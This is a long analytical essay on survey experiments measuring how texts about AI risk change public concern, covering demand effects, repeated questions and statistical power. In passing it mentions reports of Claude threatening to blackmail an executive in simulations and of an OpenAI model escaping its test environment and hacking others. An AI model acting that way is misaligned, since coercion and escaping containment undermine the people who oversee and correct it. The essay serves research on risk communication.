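None of these studies randomly assigned some people to read an op-ed and others not to. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) did this for op-eds on other subjects in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. They randomly assigned people to read one of five published op-eds or nothing, then asked everyone the same questions about all five issues. All five op-eds took libertarian positions, such as defending Wall Street or calling for a flat tax. Ekins and Kirby worked at the Cato Institute, a think tank whose scholars had written four of the op-eds. Cato paid the participants but agreed to let the researchers publish whatever they found.

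The first experiment had 3,571 participants from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The second had 2,181 political and policy professionals, such as journalists, congressional staff and academics. It left out the op-ed on climate change. The table gives each op-ed's effect on opinions about its own subject, in standard deviations.

| Subject of the op-ed | Mechanical Turk | Professionals |
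|---|---|---|
| Wall Street | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Veterans' health care | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Amtrak and infrastructure | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Flat tax | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Climate change | 0.28 | not tested |

These effects are large for two to four minutes of reading. They averaged 0.52 standard deviations on Mechanical Turk and 0.28 among the professionals, according to the *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, which corrects some figures in the paper's text without changing its conclusions. Participants gave their opinions only after reading, which rules out a testing effect.

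The professionals changed their views about half as much as the other participants on the four op-eds that both groups read. Coppock and colleagues had predicted a smaller effect for professionals because they hear more policy arguments and have more stable opinions. This resembles the gradient at Harvard, but here it cannot result from people recalling what they used to know. The two samples also differed in other ways, such as the professionals being older and having stronger party loyalties.

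Each op-ed mostly changed readers' views on its own subject. The op-ed on Amtrak, for example, did not make people noticeably more favorable to Wall Street. Of the 20 possible effects on other subjects in the Mechanical Turk experiment, only 2 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Readers evidently responded to what the op-eds said, and did not just become more libertarian in general. This does not contradict Alexander's finding that different essays had similar effects, because his essays were all about the same subject. But it makes it harder to believe that people ignore the content of what they read.

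About half of the effect remained after ten days, and nearly all of that half remained after thirty. Coppock and colleagues had expected a steady decline. They suggest that an op-ed brings certain considerations to mind, which soon fades, and also gives readers information, which lasts. If texts about AI risk work the same way, the concern people report right after reading overstates the lasting effect, and a follow-up after ten days would already show most of the loss. In Alexander's experiment, about two-thirds of the effect remained after a month.

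The study also gives some support to the Observatory's idea about trust. On Mechanical Turk, the op-eds moved Republicans by an average of 0.88 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats by 0.58. Democrats presumably had less sympathy for libertarian writers, yet they still moved in the intended direction. An unsympathetic source may therefore weaken a text without making it useless. (Sympathy with a writer's politics is of course different from trust in a news outlet.)

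Coppock and colleagues then estimated what an op-ed costs for each mind it changes. They divided the cost of producing and placing it by the number of readers who change their minds. Under the most favorable assumptions, an op-ed that costs $5,000, reaches 400,000 people and persuades 20% of them costs about 6 cents per mind changed. Under more cautious assumptions, the cost is $2.50. For an op-ed with a given total cost, doubling the number of readers halves the cost per mind changed, as does doubling the share persuaded. The estimates may be optimistic, since people in an experiment read what the researchers give them, while newspaper readers skip op-eds that look boring or disagreeable.

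The op-eds differed in how much they persuaded people. On Mechanical Turk, the one on Wall Street had two and a half times the effect of the one on climate change, a gap about five times its standard error and so very unlikely to be chance. The writing may not be the reason, because each op-ed had its own subject and its own set of questions, and people may have firmer opinions about climate change than about Wall Street. The ranking also depended on the audience. The op-ed on veterans' health care was a close second on Mechanical Turk but had only about a quarter of the leader's effect among the professionals, so testing op-eds on the general public may not show which will persuade an audience such as congressional staff.

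## The view that what a text says makes a real difference

People who think content matters can reasonably reply that Alexander's four essays made largely the same argument, so they may have done equally well because that argument works. Four geometry textbooks that all prove Pythagoras's theorem will probably teach it about equally well, but that wouldn't show that the proof is irrelevant.

The exposure effect $E$ may have two sources. Let $T$ be the effect of having the danger raised at all, and $S$ the effect of the argument that serious texts share, so that $E = T + S$. Subtracting the change among readers of one essay from the change among readers of another then gives

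$$(M + T + S + C_A) - (M + T + S + C_B) = C_A - C_B$$

$S$ cancels whether it is zero or accounts for all of $E$. Marta's exposure effect of 0.6 could be 0.1 from the subject and 0.5 from the argument, or the reverse, and the essays would still have equal effects. Alexander's control group doesn't help separate the two, because an essay about living in a simulation contains neither.

This reply defends the view that content matters, but it gives little reason to choose texts carefully. If every serious text contains the part that raises concern, a teacher can still hand out any of them. To justify choosing carefully, we need examples of one serious text raising more concern than another. Such examples exist, but most of the differences are small or hard to interpret.

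### Neutral articles about AI

One way to look for $S$ is to give people a text about AI that contains no warning. Hou and colleagues did this in the first half of 2026 with American adults who had no background in computer science. Each participant read three articles, seven or eight pages in all, and took a short comprehension test after each. They kept only people who got at least seven of the nine questions right, so the participants had evidently read the articles.

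The Doomsday packet contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. The neutral packets explained either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems, such as the one that suggests films on Netflix.

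Hou and colleagues did not compare the Doomsday readers with the other groups, but their appendix gives the averages needed to do so. The table shows the change on five-point scales, averaged over the two wordings of each neutral packet.

| Question | Doomsday | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How positive is AI's effect on society? | −0.40 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| How much can safety testing achieve? | −0.32 | +0.22 | +0.14 |
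| Could humans lose control of AI? | −0.14 | −0.35 | −0.72 |

Unlike the Doomsday readers, people who read the neutral packets became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society and slightly more confident in safety testing. Relative to where each group started, the Doomsday readers ended up about half a point more negative than the neutral readers on both questions. Reading about AI for half an hour is therefore not enough to make people worry about it.

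Hou and colleagues asked different questions about losing control before and after the reading, so agreement fell in every group, even among people who had just read about catastrophe. Participants first rated statements that were easy to accept, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions, and later rated harder ones, such as that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. The drop in the Doomsday group was inconclusive on its own, as Hou and colleagues report. But every group got the same questions, so subtracting one group's change from another's removes the effect of switching questions. The Doomsday readers then come out about 0.4 points more worried about losing control than the neutral readers. Judging by the p-values in the appendix, chance would very rarely produce a gap that large.

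The two kinds of neutral packet also differ from each other on this question, by nearly as much. The packet on language models included an MIT Technology Review article about how nobody knows exactly why these systems work so well, and one of the later statements was that AI systems may act in ways nobody fully understands. People seem to have answered partly from what they had just read. (Or they may have been picturing different things. "AI system" sounds less threatening to someone who has spent half an hour on film recommendations.)

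There was moderate evidence that the Doomsday packet had no effect on whom people hold responsible when AI causes harm, or on their views about AI replacing doctors, teachers and other workers. The packet was mainly about catastrophe, so this result fits the idea that readers respond to what a text is about better than the idea that they become gloomier about AI in general.

The comparison has some weaknesses. About 10% of the people assigned to a neutral packet were excluded, compared with 3% of those assigned to Doomsday, so the groups may have become slightly less alike. Anyone reading excerpts about catastrophe can also guess which answers the researchers expect.

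All of this is also compatible with the view that any serious text on AI risk raises concern, since an explainer on recommendation systems isn't such a text. Hou and colleagues' data rule out only the crudest version, in which merely thinking about AI raises concern. The Doomsday packet combined a danger, a famous scientist who believes in it, some experiments and an argument, and any of these could have raised readers' concern. To isolate the argument's effect, researchers would need another packet reporting that Hinton is worried without explaining why.

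### Changing only the wording

Hou and colleagues' main experiment varied the style of the neutral packets. They wrote each packet in two versions with the same facts, one describing AI as if it were a person and one avoiding this. For example, one version of the packet on recommendation systems describes them as "smart engines" that make predictions, while the other describes them as sets of algorithms that companies use to make predictions.

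Hou and colleagues found that the wording made almost no difference. When they pooled the data for both technologies, the results favored no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. They suggest that a text's substance may matter more than its style.

That is plausible, but the test compared a large change in substance with a small change in style. To vary the substance, it replaced an explainer with a warning about catastrophe, but to vary the style, it changed only verbs and grammatical subjects. The difference between Urban's explainer and Cantor's academic summary is somewhere in between, since they make similar claims but differ greatly in length, tone and examples. Hou and colleagues also changed the wording only in neutral texts. The same edits, such as saying that an AI system "wants" something, might matter more in a warning.

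### Headlines about extinction and about present harms

If content matters, a text should affect people's views on its own subject more than their views on neighboring subjects. Hoes and Gilardi measured both effects. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in subject but not in style. Each participant outside the control group saw five items on one subject.

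They ran the experiment three times in 2024, with 3,000 Americans, then 3,000 people split between Britain and the United States, then 4,800 Americans. The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harms and immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, compared with the control group.

| Effect on a five-point scale | Existential harms | Immediate harms |
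|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | +0.28 | +0.18 |
| Study 3 | +0.25 | +0.12 |

The headlines raised concern about their own subject most, but concern about harms they did not mention seems to have risen about half to two-thirds as much. This fits neither view neatly. If only the general impression of danger mattered, the two columns should be about equal. If readers took in only what the headlines said, the right-hand column should be near zero, as it mostly was for Coppock and colleagues' op-eds.

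The spillover is the less certain of the two findings. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and anyone who tests that many will find some significant results by luck, so they also report p-values adjusted for the number of tests. After adjustment, the 0.12 is no longer significant, while both figures for existential harms still are. On a ten-point version of the question in Study 3, even the effect on existential harms was not significant after adjustment.

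Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes, and they found no consistent sign that it does. In Study 2, people who had seen the extinction headlines rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after adjustment, but in Study 3 they rated it 0.11 points higher. Every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Hoes concludes, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that governments and funders might still be distracted even if individual readers are not.

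Their article gives regression results only for the extinction headlines. It would be useful to know how much the headlines about present harms raised concern about extinction. If they raised it nearly as much as the extinction headlines did, then almost any bad news about AI would raise that concern, with or without a serious argument.

The experiment is also a problem for the shared-argument reply. Five headlines with opening lines have room to claim that AI might escape human control, but hardly any room to explain why a system built to cure cancer would resist being switched off. Yet they raised people's ratings. Perhaps serious texts raise concern just because they share the claim that AI could be catastrophic, made by someone who seems credible. That claim is part of what a text says, but it takes only one sentence, and every text on AI risk already contains it.

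### Stories about one victim

Some experiments compare one warning with another. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward, Noetel and colleagues describe a study that Tabi Ward led for an honours thesis. They wrote short stories about harms from AI, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one that followed a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the same problem. They drafted the stories with ChatGPT and edited them to match in length and tone.

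The 1,794 participants, in the United States, Britain and Australia, each rated their concern before and after reading one story. Every story raised concern, and stories about a single victim raised it more. Psychologists know the same pattern from charity appeals, where people respond more strongly to one person in need than to a large number. They call it the identifiable victim effect.

The difference was 0.06 points (standard error 0.03), equivalent to the victim's story moving six more readers in every hundred up by one point. It was statistically significant (p = 0.016), but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to about 0.1 points.

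Ward and colleagues do not report how much concern rose overall or how many points their scale had, so their post doesn't show how the gap compares with the rise. If the stories raised concern by half a point, as Alexander's essays did, the gap would be about an eighth of the rise. Both views would then be partly right, because one version would raise concern more than the other, but nearly all of the rise would come from what the two versions have in common. The data are public, so someone could calculate the actual ratio.

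Ward and colleagues attribute the gap to vividness. Participants rated the stories about one victim as more vivid, and the difference in concern that remained after adjusting for those ratings was small and not significant. This mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because participants were randomly assigned to a version of the story but not to a level of vividness. Some readers might have rated a story as vivid because it alarmed them, which would produce much the same results.

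It is also doubtful whether the finding carries over to AI risk in the sense used here. Most of the stories were about harms that have already happened to someone, and extinction has no identifiable victim yet, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. However, their most compelling story was invented and described a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post was not at all sure that the advice applied to existential risk, because scenarios specific enough to be vivid seem to backfire. The commenter gave no data, but the worry is reasonable, because a detailed story about how AI kills everyone gives a skeptical reader more details to find implausible.

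A reader of the version on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the goal of raising concern, arguing that concern may be a good proxy when people have understood something true but is a poor target otherwise. Ward and colleagues had recommended replacing an AI researcher's thought experiment, about asking an AI to copy a strawberry down to the cell, with an image of billions of AIs doing paid work and buying more hardware. The reader pointed out that the strawberry was meant to illustrate a technical problem, not to alarm anyone.

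### Fear, hope and a mixture

The clearest case of one warning working better than another comes from an Oxford master's dissertation. Its author, Johanna, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI is advancing fast and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the risks, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

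This design comes close to holding the shared argument fixed while varying the rest, and the results depended on what Johanna asked.

| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| How high is the existential risk from AI? | Fear article highest, then mixed, then hope |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI? | All three above the control group, with no significant differences among them |
| Should AI developers pause for six months? | Fear article had the strongest effect |
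| Will you read or talk about AI risk? | Fear and hope articles slightly above the control group |

The fear article had its largest effect at the ends of the seven-point risk scale. Its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low, and 9% of them called it extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. If the four groups were equal in size, about 27 people who read the fear article called the risk extremely high, compared with about 6 in the control group.

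If Johanna had asked only about regulation, the dissertation would have looked like a repeat of Alexander's result, with three different texts doing about equally well. The same people's answers about the level of risk show that the texts were not interchangeable. A finding of equal performance on one question is thus weak evidence that readers took the same thing from each text. (The hope article even had the highest average support for regulation, though the lead was not significant.)

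Johanna also looked at why the articles differed. Fear raised people's estimates of the risk, but readers found the fear article less credible, which lowered their estimates. People's views on regulation seemed to be affected by whether they believed it would work, and the hope article was better at convincing them that it would. These explanations have the same weakness as the one about vividness, since nobody randomly assigned fear or credibility.

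In a comment, Otto of the Existential Risk Observatory raised the more basic objection that there was only one article for each emotion, so something other than emotion could have caused the differences. The fear article might have had a better opening or a more memorable example. Adding readers would measure each article's effect more precisely, but there would still be only one article for each emotion. To show that fear works better than hope, Johanna would have needed several articles of each kind, with the frightening ones doing better on average.

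The objection weakens any advice that writers should frighten people, but it does much less to weaken the claim that content matters, because a better opening or example is also part of the content in a loose sense. Whatever the reason, one article on AI risk raised perceived risk more than another that made the same basic case.

Johanna asks readers to interpret the results cautiously. The study was her first of this kind, she had one summer to write it, and she says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses. With so many outcomes, some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. The ordering on perceived existential risk is more credible than the other results because it appeared on all of her measures of that risk, including estimates of its likelihood within five and ten years.

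### Which messages people pick

The largest differences between messages come from a test meant to find which ones would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. It did not measure changes in concern. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach and colleagues, tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

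They used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and chooses the most compelling and the least compelling. Then four more appear, and so on for 15 rounds. Each person sees every message about three times on average, and each message comes up about 3,500 times across the whole sample. The simplest way to score a message is

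$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen as most compelling} - \text{times chosen as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}$$

A message shown 3,500 times, and picked as the favorite 1,200 times and the least favorite 500 times, would score 0.2. The advantage over ordinary ratings is that people have to choose between messages. If they rated 18 messages from 1 to 5, many would give nearly all of them a 4, and some people tend to give higher marks than others.

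Jobs scored highest on average. Children came second and had the most consistent results across its three messages. Weapons of mass destruction came third, followed by mental health and inequality, with existential risk last. The abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but according to the results section it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

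The messages also varied in tactic. Some stated a risk, some appealed to consensus, and some told a story. Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme counted for more: messages about jobs and children did well however they were framed. With only three messages per theme, though, a single bad one can drag down an average. That happened to mental health, where a message in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality did so poorly that the theme's average rises to zero without it. (Ward and colleagues might have expected a personal story like that to do well.)

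A MaxDiff score only compares messages with each other. Every round produces one favorite and one least favorite, so the scores of all the messages add up to about zero, and some must be negative even if every message is good. If each message about existential risk raised a reader's concern by half a point and each message about jobs raised it by a full point, existential risk would get a negative score even though its messages worked. One theme would still come first if none of the messages had any effect. The test therefore shows which messages people pick as most compelling, but it doesn't measure whether any of them changed anyone's concern or led anyone to act.

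People may also misjudge what would move them. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the risk to politics and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. They might therefore find a message about jobs compelling and still not sign a petition.

Trippenbach and colleagues advocate the strategy that their test supports. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which published earlier polling on the same themes, and they spend most of the paper arguing that campaigners should talk about jobs and relationships instead of extinction. They hope that public pressure over everyday harms will lead to audits, safety testing and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe, though they admit that it might stall at measures like parental controls for chatbots. They also wrote the messages they tested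 and had a view about which should win. This doesn't make the test wrong, and it is hard to explain the low score for existential risk by a few words of biased phrasing.

Part of their argument conflicts with the experiments. They say that reminders of death make people defensive, so most of the public will dismiss warnings of extinction. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of this happening with AI. In Hoes and Gilardi's studies, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of that risk, and in Johanna's, the most frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Those readers did not dismiss the warning, at least in the few minutes before they answered. Extinction may still be a poor subject for a petition, since people can believe in a danger and do nothing about it.

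More recent message testing suggests that campaigners may not have to choose between themes. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used a dial to record their reactions to messages about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a sequence that worked with both sexes and both ideologies. The sequence starts with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then covers a recent case of an OpenAI model escaping its test environment and hacking others, and ends with catastrophe. Like MaxDiff, a dial records how people react to a message, not what they believe afterward.

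## The view that part of the rise comes from the measurement

Skeptics of these studies worry mainly about demand effects. Readers of a warning can usually tell what its writer hopes to hear, and some may report more concern than they feel.

A commenter called suntzuanime made this objection under Slate Star Codex's post about the five-essay experiment. Suntzuanime wrote that participants could easily tell the control essay from the others, so a small effect might just be people politely answering "yeah I guess" instead of "I dunno maybe". Alexander replied that some participants had not realized they were in the control group. He also said that results for the half of the sample that took no pre-test matched those for the other half.

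This reply rules out only part of the measurement effect $M$, which is the sum of $R$, the effect of having answered the question before, and $D$, the wish to please. The final answers of people who took the pre-test contain $R + D$. Everyone else's contain only $D$, since they too know that a 7 will please whoever wrote the warning more than a 5. If both halves end up with the same average, $R$ must be close to zero, so people were neither sticking to their first answer nor worrying more because the pre-test had made them think. But $D$ is in both averages, so it could be any size.

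Suntzuanime gave much the same answer, and wondered whether the result would replicate "if someone less beloved than you tried to run it".

The follow-up survey is some evidence against politeness as an explanation for the rise. About two-thirds of the effect remained after a month, when nobody had an essay in front of them. However, the same well-liked blogger was asking the questions, so respondents may still have been polite.

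### A poll with a control argument

In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran a poll for AI Impacts whose participants had no particular reason to like them. They wanted to know whether the arguments for AI risk that they found weakest would also fail to persuade the American public. The first results confused them, so they ran four rounds in total, with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round.

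Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one short argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. There were ten real arguments, including that AI could be like a second species, that it could give people catastrophic tools, and that experts are worried. An eleventh, the "control argument", was introduced in the same words as the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

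In the main round, the real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. 20% of participants raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. If those were 100 and 75 people, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in fifteen. So the rise nearly disappeared when strangers ran the test. The lack of affection for the author may not be the reason, though, because these arguments were also much shorter than Alexander's essays and the question was about probability instead of concern.

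The control argument, which was about music, raised estimates more than two of the ten real arguments did, but less than the other eight. This is a problem for the view that any serious text will raise estimates. Its defenders could reply that a few sentences hardly count as a serious text, or that the control's introduction had already raised the possibility of a threat, which might be enough to raise estimates by itself.

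The control argument also ranked third for how compelling people found it, perhaps because they judged it as an argument about music. Either way, the ratings were a poor guide to which arguments changed people's estimates. This is a reason for caution about relying on rankings of messages by how compelling people find them, such as the MaxDiff test that put existential risk last.

The argument from expert opinion ranked last at raising estimates. It included 5% as an example of the substantial chance that experts assign to human extinction. Participants' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, so a commenter suggested that many had lowered theirs toward the experts' number. If so, they were responding to the argument's content, and it might have raised the estimates of people who started at 1%. Its last-place ranking would then depend on these participants' starting estimates.

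The ranking is also fragile because each argument had only about 45 readers in the main round. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5, cut their estimate from 26% to 0%, and commented that most people expect AI to turn out well. In a group of 45, one such answer lowers the average by nearly 0.6 percentage points, almost half the overall rise. Grace describes the poll as "small and scrappy" and says it involved no careful analysis or error checking.

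The answer format mattered too. People who clicked on a range gave substantially lower first estimates than those who used a slider or a text box. Young thinks the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. How concerned a group appears can therefore depend on the answer format, which makes it risky to compare probabilities across studies.

### When the argument comes with counterarguments

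Grace and Young were confused at first because people mostly lowered their estimates, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. They now think this happened because they had listed counterarguments under each argument. With the counterarguments included, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about one time in eighty. When they removed the counterarguments, estimates went up on average.

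They made this change between rounds and did not randomly assign people to the two versions, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The result is still the clearest exception so far to the rule that reading about AI risk raises concern, because these people read a real argument for AI risk and became less worried.

The reversal does not show whether people were being polite or were persuaded. They might have taken the counterarguments, which came last, as a sign of what Grace and Young believed and tried to please them, or they might have found the counterarguments convincing. Objections do not always have this effect. The Harvard audience heard about half an hour of them and still raised its estimates, although Soares was there to answer them. A commenter suggested that AI Impacts follow each counterargument with a response in future surveys, which might reveal the effect of the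 argument itself.

### How far people go to please researchers

Mummolo and Peterson tested whether people adjust their answers to suit researchers. In five surveys with more than 12,000 participants, they repeated well-known political science experiments and randomly told some people the hypothesis beforehand. In one experiment, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally. The hypothesis was that they would be more willing to allow it if the article stressed free speech. If participants wanted to help the researchers, stressing free speech should have had a larger effect on those who knew the hypothesis, but it did not. In other experiments, Mummolo and Peterson told some participants one hypothesis and others the opposite, and that made no difference either.

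They then offered people 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, the offer increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by about 5 in another. It did not change the effect in samples from the survey company Qualtrics.

The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) presents the objection, from a researcher named Sood, that participants may fail to help confirm a hypothesis because they are not paying attention. Many of Mummolo and Peterson's participants could not pick out the hypothesis from a list minutes after reading it. Their results would then be weak evidence about people who choose to read a long essay to the end. But inattention can't be the whole explanation, because some people on Mechanical Turk evidently understood the hypothesis well enough to confirm it for 25 cents, yet didn't do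 so when the researchers merely told them what it was.

Mummolo and Peterson also estimated how bad the problem could be. On a scale from 0 to 100, an experiment's effect was 6 points larger among participants who had guessed the purpose of an earlier experiment without help than among the others. The gap was not statistically significant. If it was real and came entirely from a wish to please, it would inflate the average effect by 2 to 3 points, since only about 38% of people had guessed the purpose. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that this would rarely matter except in studies of very small effects, but several of the effects in this literature are small.

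De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) found a similar size by a different method in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. In 11 classic tasks, they changed what participants believed the researchers wanted and used the responses to set limits on the demand effect. The limits averaged 0.13 standard deviations, or about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale if concern about AI has a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

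Demand effects could be larger in studies of AI risk than in De Quidt and colleagues' experiments, which included games where pleasing the researcher can mean earning less money. People lose no money by ticking 7 instead of 6. The purpose of a before-and-after study is also unusually obvious, because people answer a question, read a warning, and see the same question again. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects*, conclude that good design normally deals with the problem, but a study without a control group lacks one of the main safeguards.

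### Asking the same question twice

Repeating a question could distort the results even if participants aren't trying to please anyone. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared experiments that asked the question beforehand with ones that asked it only afterward. Across six studies, the results tended to be the same. They recommended asking beforehand, because knowing where each person started makes the estimates more precise.

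Jordan and colleagues repeated the test with far more people and found the distortion of about a fifth mentioned earlier. In one of their experiments, some participants learned that foreign aid makes up only about 1% of the federal budget. On Prolific, the platform that the Existential Risk Observatory used, learning this raised support for foreign aid by 11 percentage points among people asked only afterward, but by 7 among those also asked beforehand. Putting more questions between the two measurements didn't reduce the distortion.

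If asking beforehand makes people stick to their first answer, a study that asks twice will understate the effect of a text. For the skeptic to be right, it would have to overstate it. Jordan and colleagues found that the effect shrank mostly among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, which suggests that people who remember their first answer try to be consistent. They warn that this is only suggestive, because the texts affected who reported correctly.

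Alexander saw no such difference, but his check may have missed it. A shrinkage of one-fifth would be about 0.1 points on his scale. With roughly 1,800 people in each half and a standard deviation of 2.5, his check would usually miss a difference that small. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) show a similar failure in experiments where each person receives two treatments in turn and the first may affect the response to the second. They altered real data to create this distortion, and the usual test did not detect it. They recommend that researchers calculate how large a distortion would have to be to overturn their conclusion.

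We can learn only a limited amount about the AI studies from Clifford and Jordan's findings. Both teams compared people who received different texts or questions, which cancels out any drift that affects everyone equally. A before-and-after study with no control group includes that drift in the change it measures.

Other evidence suggests that the drift is small. Hou and colleagues' neutral packets left people slightly more positive about AI's effect on society, so answering twice with reading about AI in between doesn't automatically make people gloomier. The AI Impacts poll also found a rise of just 1.3 points, which includes the effects of repetition, politeness and the arguments themselves. If repetition and politeness regularly added 5 points, the rise should have been much larger, unless the arguments were lowering people's estimates.

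### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Noah Wilson ran a pilot study without first asking participants how concerned they were. Each of 100 Americans read one of four short texts: a summary of experts' views, an explanation of how AI might pursue its goals too literally, an analogy for superintelligence, or a story about gradually losing control. They then reported how the text had affected their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Of the participants, 79% said they had become more concerned, including 21% who said "much more concerned".

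That figure is far higher than those from studies that measured people's answers twice. Only 20% of AI Impacts' participants raised their estimates, and at Harvard a third did. Wilson had no control group, and 20 of the 100 readers were friends and family. In the acknowledgments, Wilson thanks friends and family for listening to months of talk about AI risk, even if some did so only out of politeness.

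The wording of the question is probably a bigger problem than the friends. In *Asking About Attitude Change*, Graham and Coppock (2021) show that people asked how their opinion changed often report their current opinion instead. In one experiment, they told people that Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator, had been accused of sexual harassment, and 87% of Democrats said this made them less likely to support him. But when Graham and Coppock randomly assigned people to read about Cornish with or without the accusation, the accusation made almost no difference to Democrats' support and lowered Republicans' support by 2 points on a seven-point scale. Most of the Democrats had apparently used the question to say they didn't like him.

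Someone who was already worried about AI might tell Wilson they were "more concerned" just to say that they were concerned. Graham and Coppock found that people reported less change if they could state their current opinion first, but Wilson asked only about change.

Graham and Coppock recommend asking people their opinion now, and then what it would have been if they had not known the information. The answers are still guesses, but they came closer to the experimental results. (The *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* correct four small errors and leave this conclusion unchanged.) SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* reports a similar gap in a survey about a new COVID variant. When asked directly about change, 39% said they had become more concerned, compared with 17% under Graham and Coppock's method. If Wilson's figure shrank by the same proportion, it would fall from 79%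 to about 34%, close to the share of people at Harvard who chose a higher estimate. The match may be a coincidence, but the question format could plausibly account for most of the difference.

People are bad at noticing such changes. Jordan and colleagues could check this because they had both of each person's answers. Of the people whose answers had changed, only 39% named the right direction, half said nothing had changed, and the rest named the wrong direction. About as many people reported a change as had changed, but these were often different people.

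Wilson's comparison between the texts is less vulnerable to this problem, because all four groups answered the same question. The story about gradually losing control scored highest and the explanation of literal goals lowest, but the differences among the four were not significant. The experts' text scored higher than the one on literal goals even though it mentioned a 5% chance of extinction, the kind of figure that may explain why the expert argument did badly in the AI Impacts poll. If that difference is real, the form of the question may explain it. People who are asked for a probability can lower their answer toward 5%, which they can't do when asked how their concern changed.

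### How much of the rise is left

The table roughly corrects for participants' wish to please the researchers. It gives each rise as a percentage of the length of its scale, then subtracts 3 points, the worst case in Mummolo and Peterson.

| Study | Design | Reported rise | After subtracting 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 (concern) | Before and after, no control group | 12% | 9% |
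| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 1 (existential harms) | Afterward only, with a control group | 7% | 4% |
| Kestin and Soares (probability) | Before and after, no control group | 6% | 3% |
| Slate Star Codex (concern) | Before and after, with a control essay | 6% | 3% |
| AI Impacts (probability) | Before and after, with a control argument | 1% | nothing |

The real demand effect is probably smaller than this in ordinary online surveys, since people whom Mummolo and Peterson told what the researchers expected to find did not change their answers to match. Most of the rise in the Observatory's study is therefore likely to be a real change in what people thought just after reading. Asking people twice could also have caused some drift, but probably not enough to explain a rise that large. Hoes and Gilardi's result is smaller, but their design makes it more secure. In the AI Impacts poll, measurement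 could explain the whole rise.

The Harvard and Slate Star Codex results are harder to judge, because the table's 3 points come from surveys run by strangers. Kestin and Soares's audience answered anonymously, but they had just spent an hour in a room with the speaker. Alexander was testing his own fans, and modest politeness could explain all of his half-point rise. At least half of the rise in each study is probably real, and this is more likely for Alexander's because so much of it lasted a month. Wilson's 79% shows that most readers were willing to call themselves more concerned, but it is not a usable estimate of how many became more concerned.

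## Whether the experiments could have detected a better argument

Comparing two texts about AI risk cancels out measurement effects but not noise. With too few readers, a better text can show no advantage, and equally good texts can look different. Alexander may have missed a useful difference between his essays, while the gaps between the Existential Risk Observatory's news items may be mostly due to chance.

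### What Alexander could have missed

Alexander compared the average concern of four groups of about 700 readers each. If answers have a standard deviation of $s$ and each essay has $n$ readers, the typical chance error in the difference between two essays' averages (the standard error) is $s\sqrt{2/n}$. Assuming $s$ is 2 points and $n$ is 700, this is about 0.11 points.

A gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, or 0.21 points here. But if one essay really were better by exactly 0.21, chance would push the measured gap below that line half the time. Researchers usually want to find a real difference at least four times out of five, which they call 80% power. The real gap then has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, making 2.8 in all:

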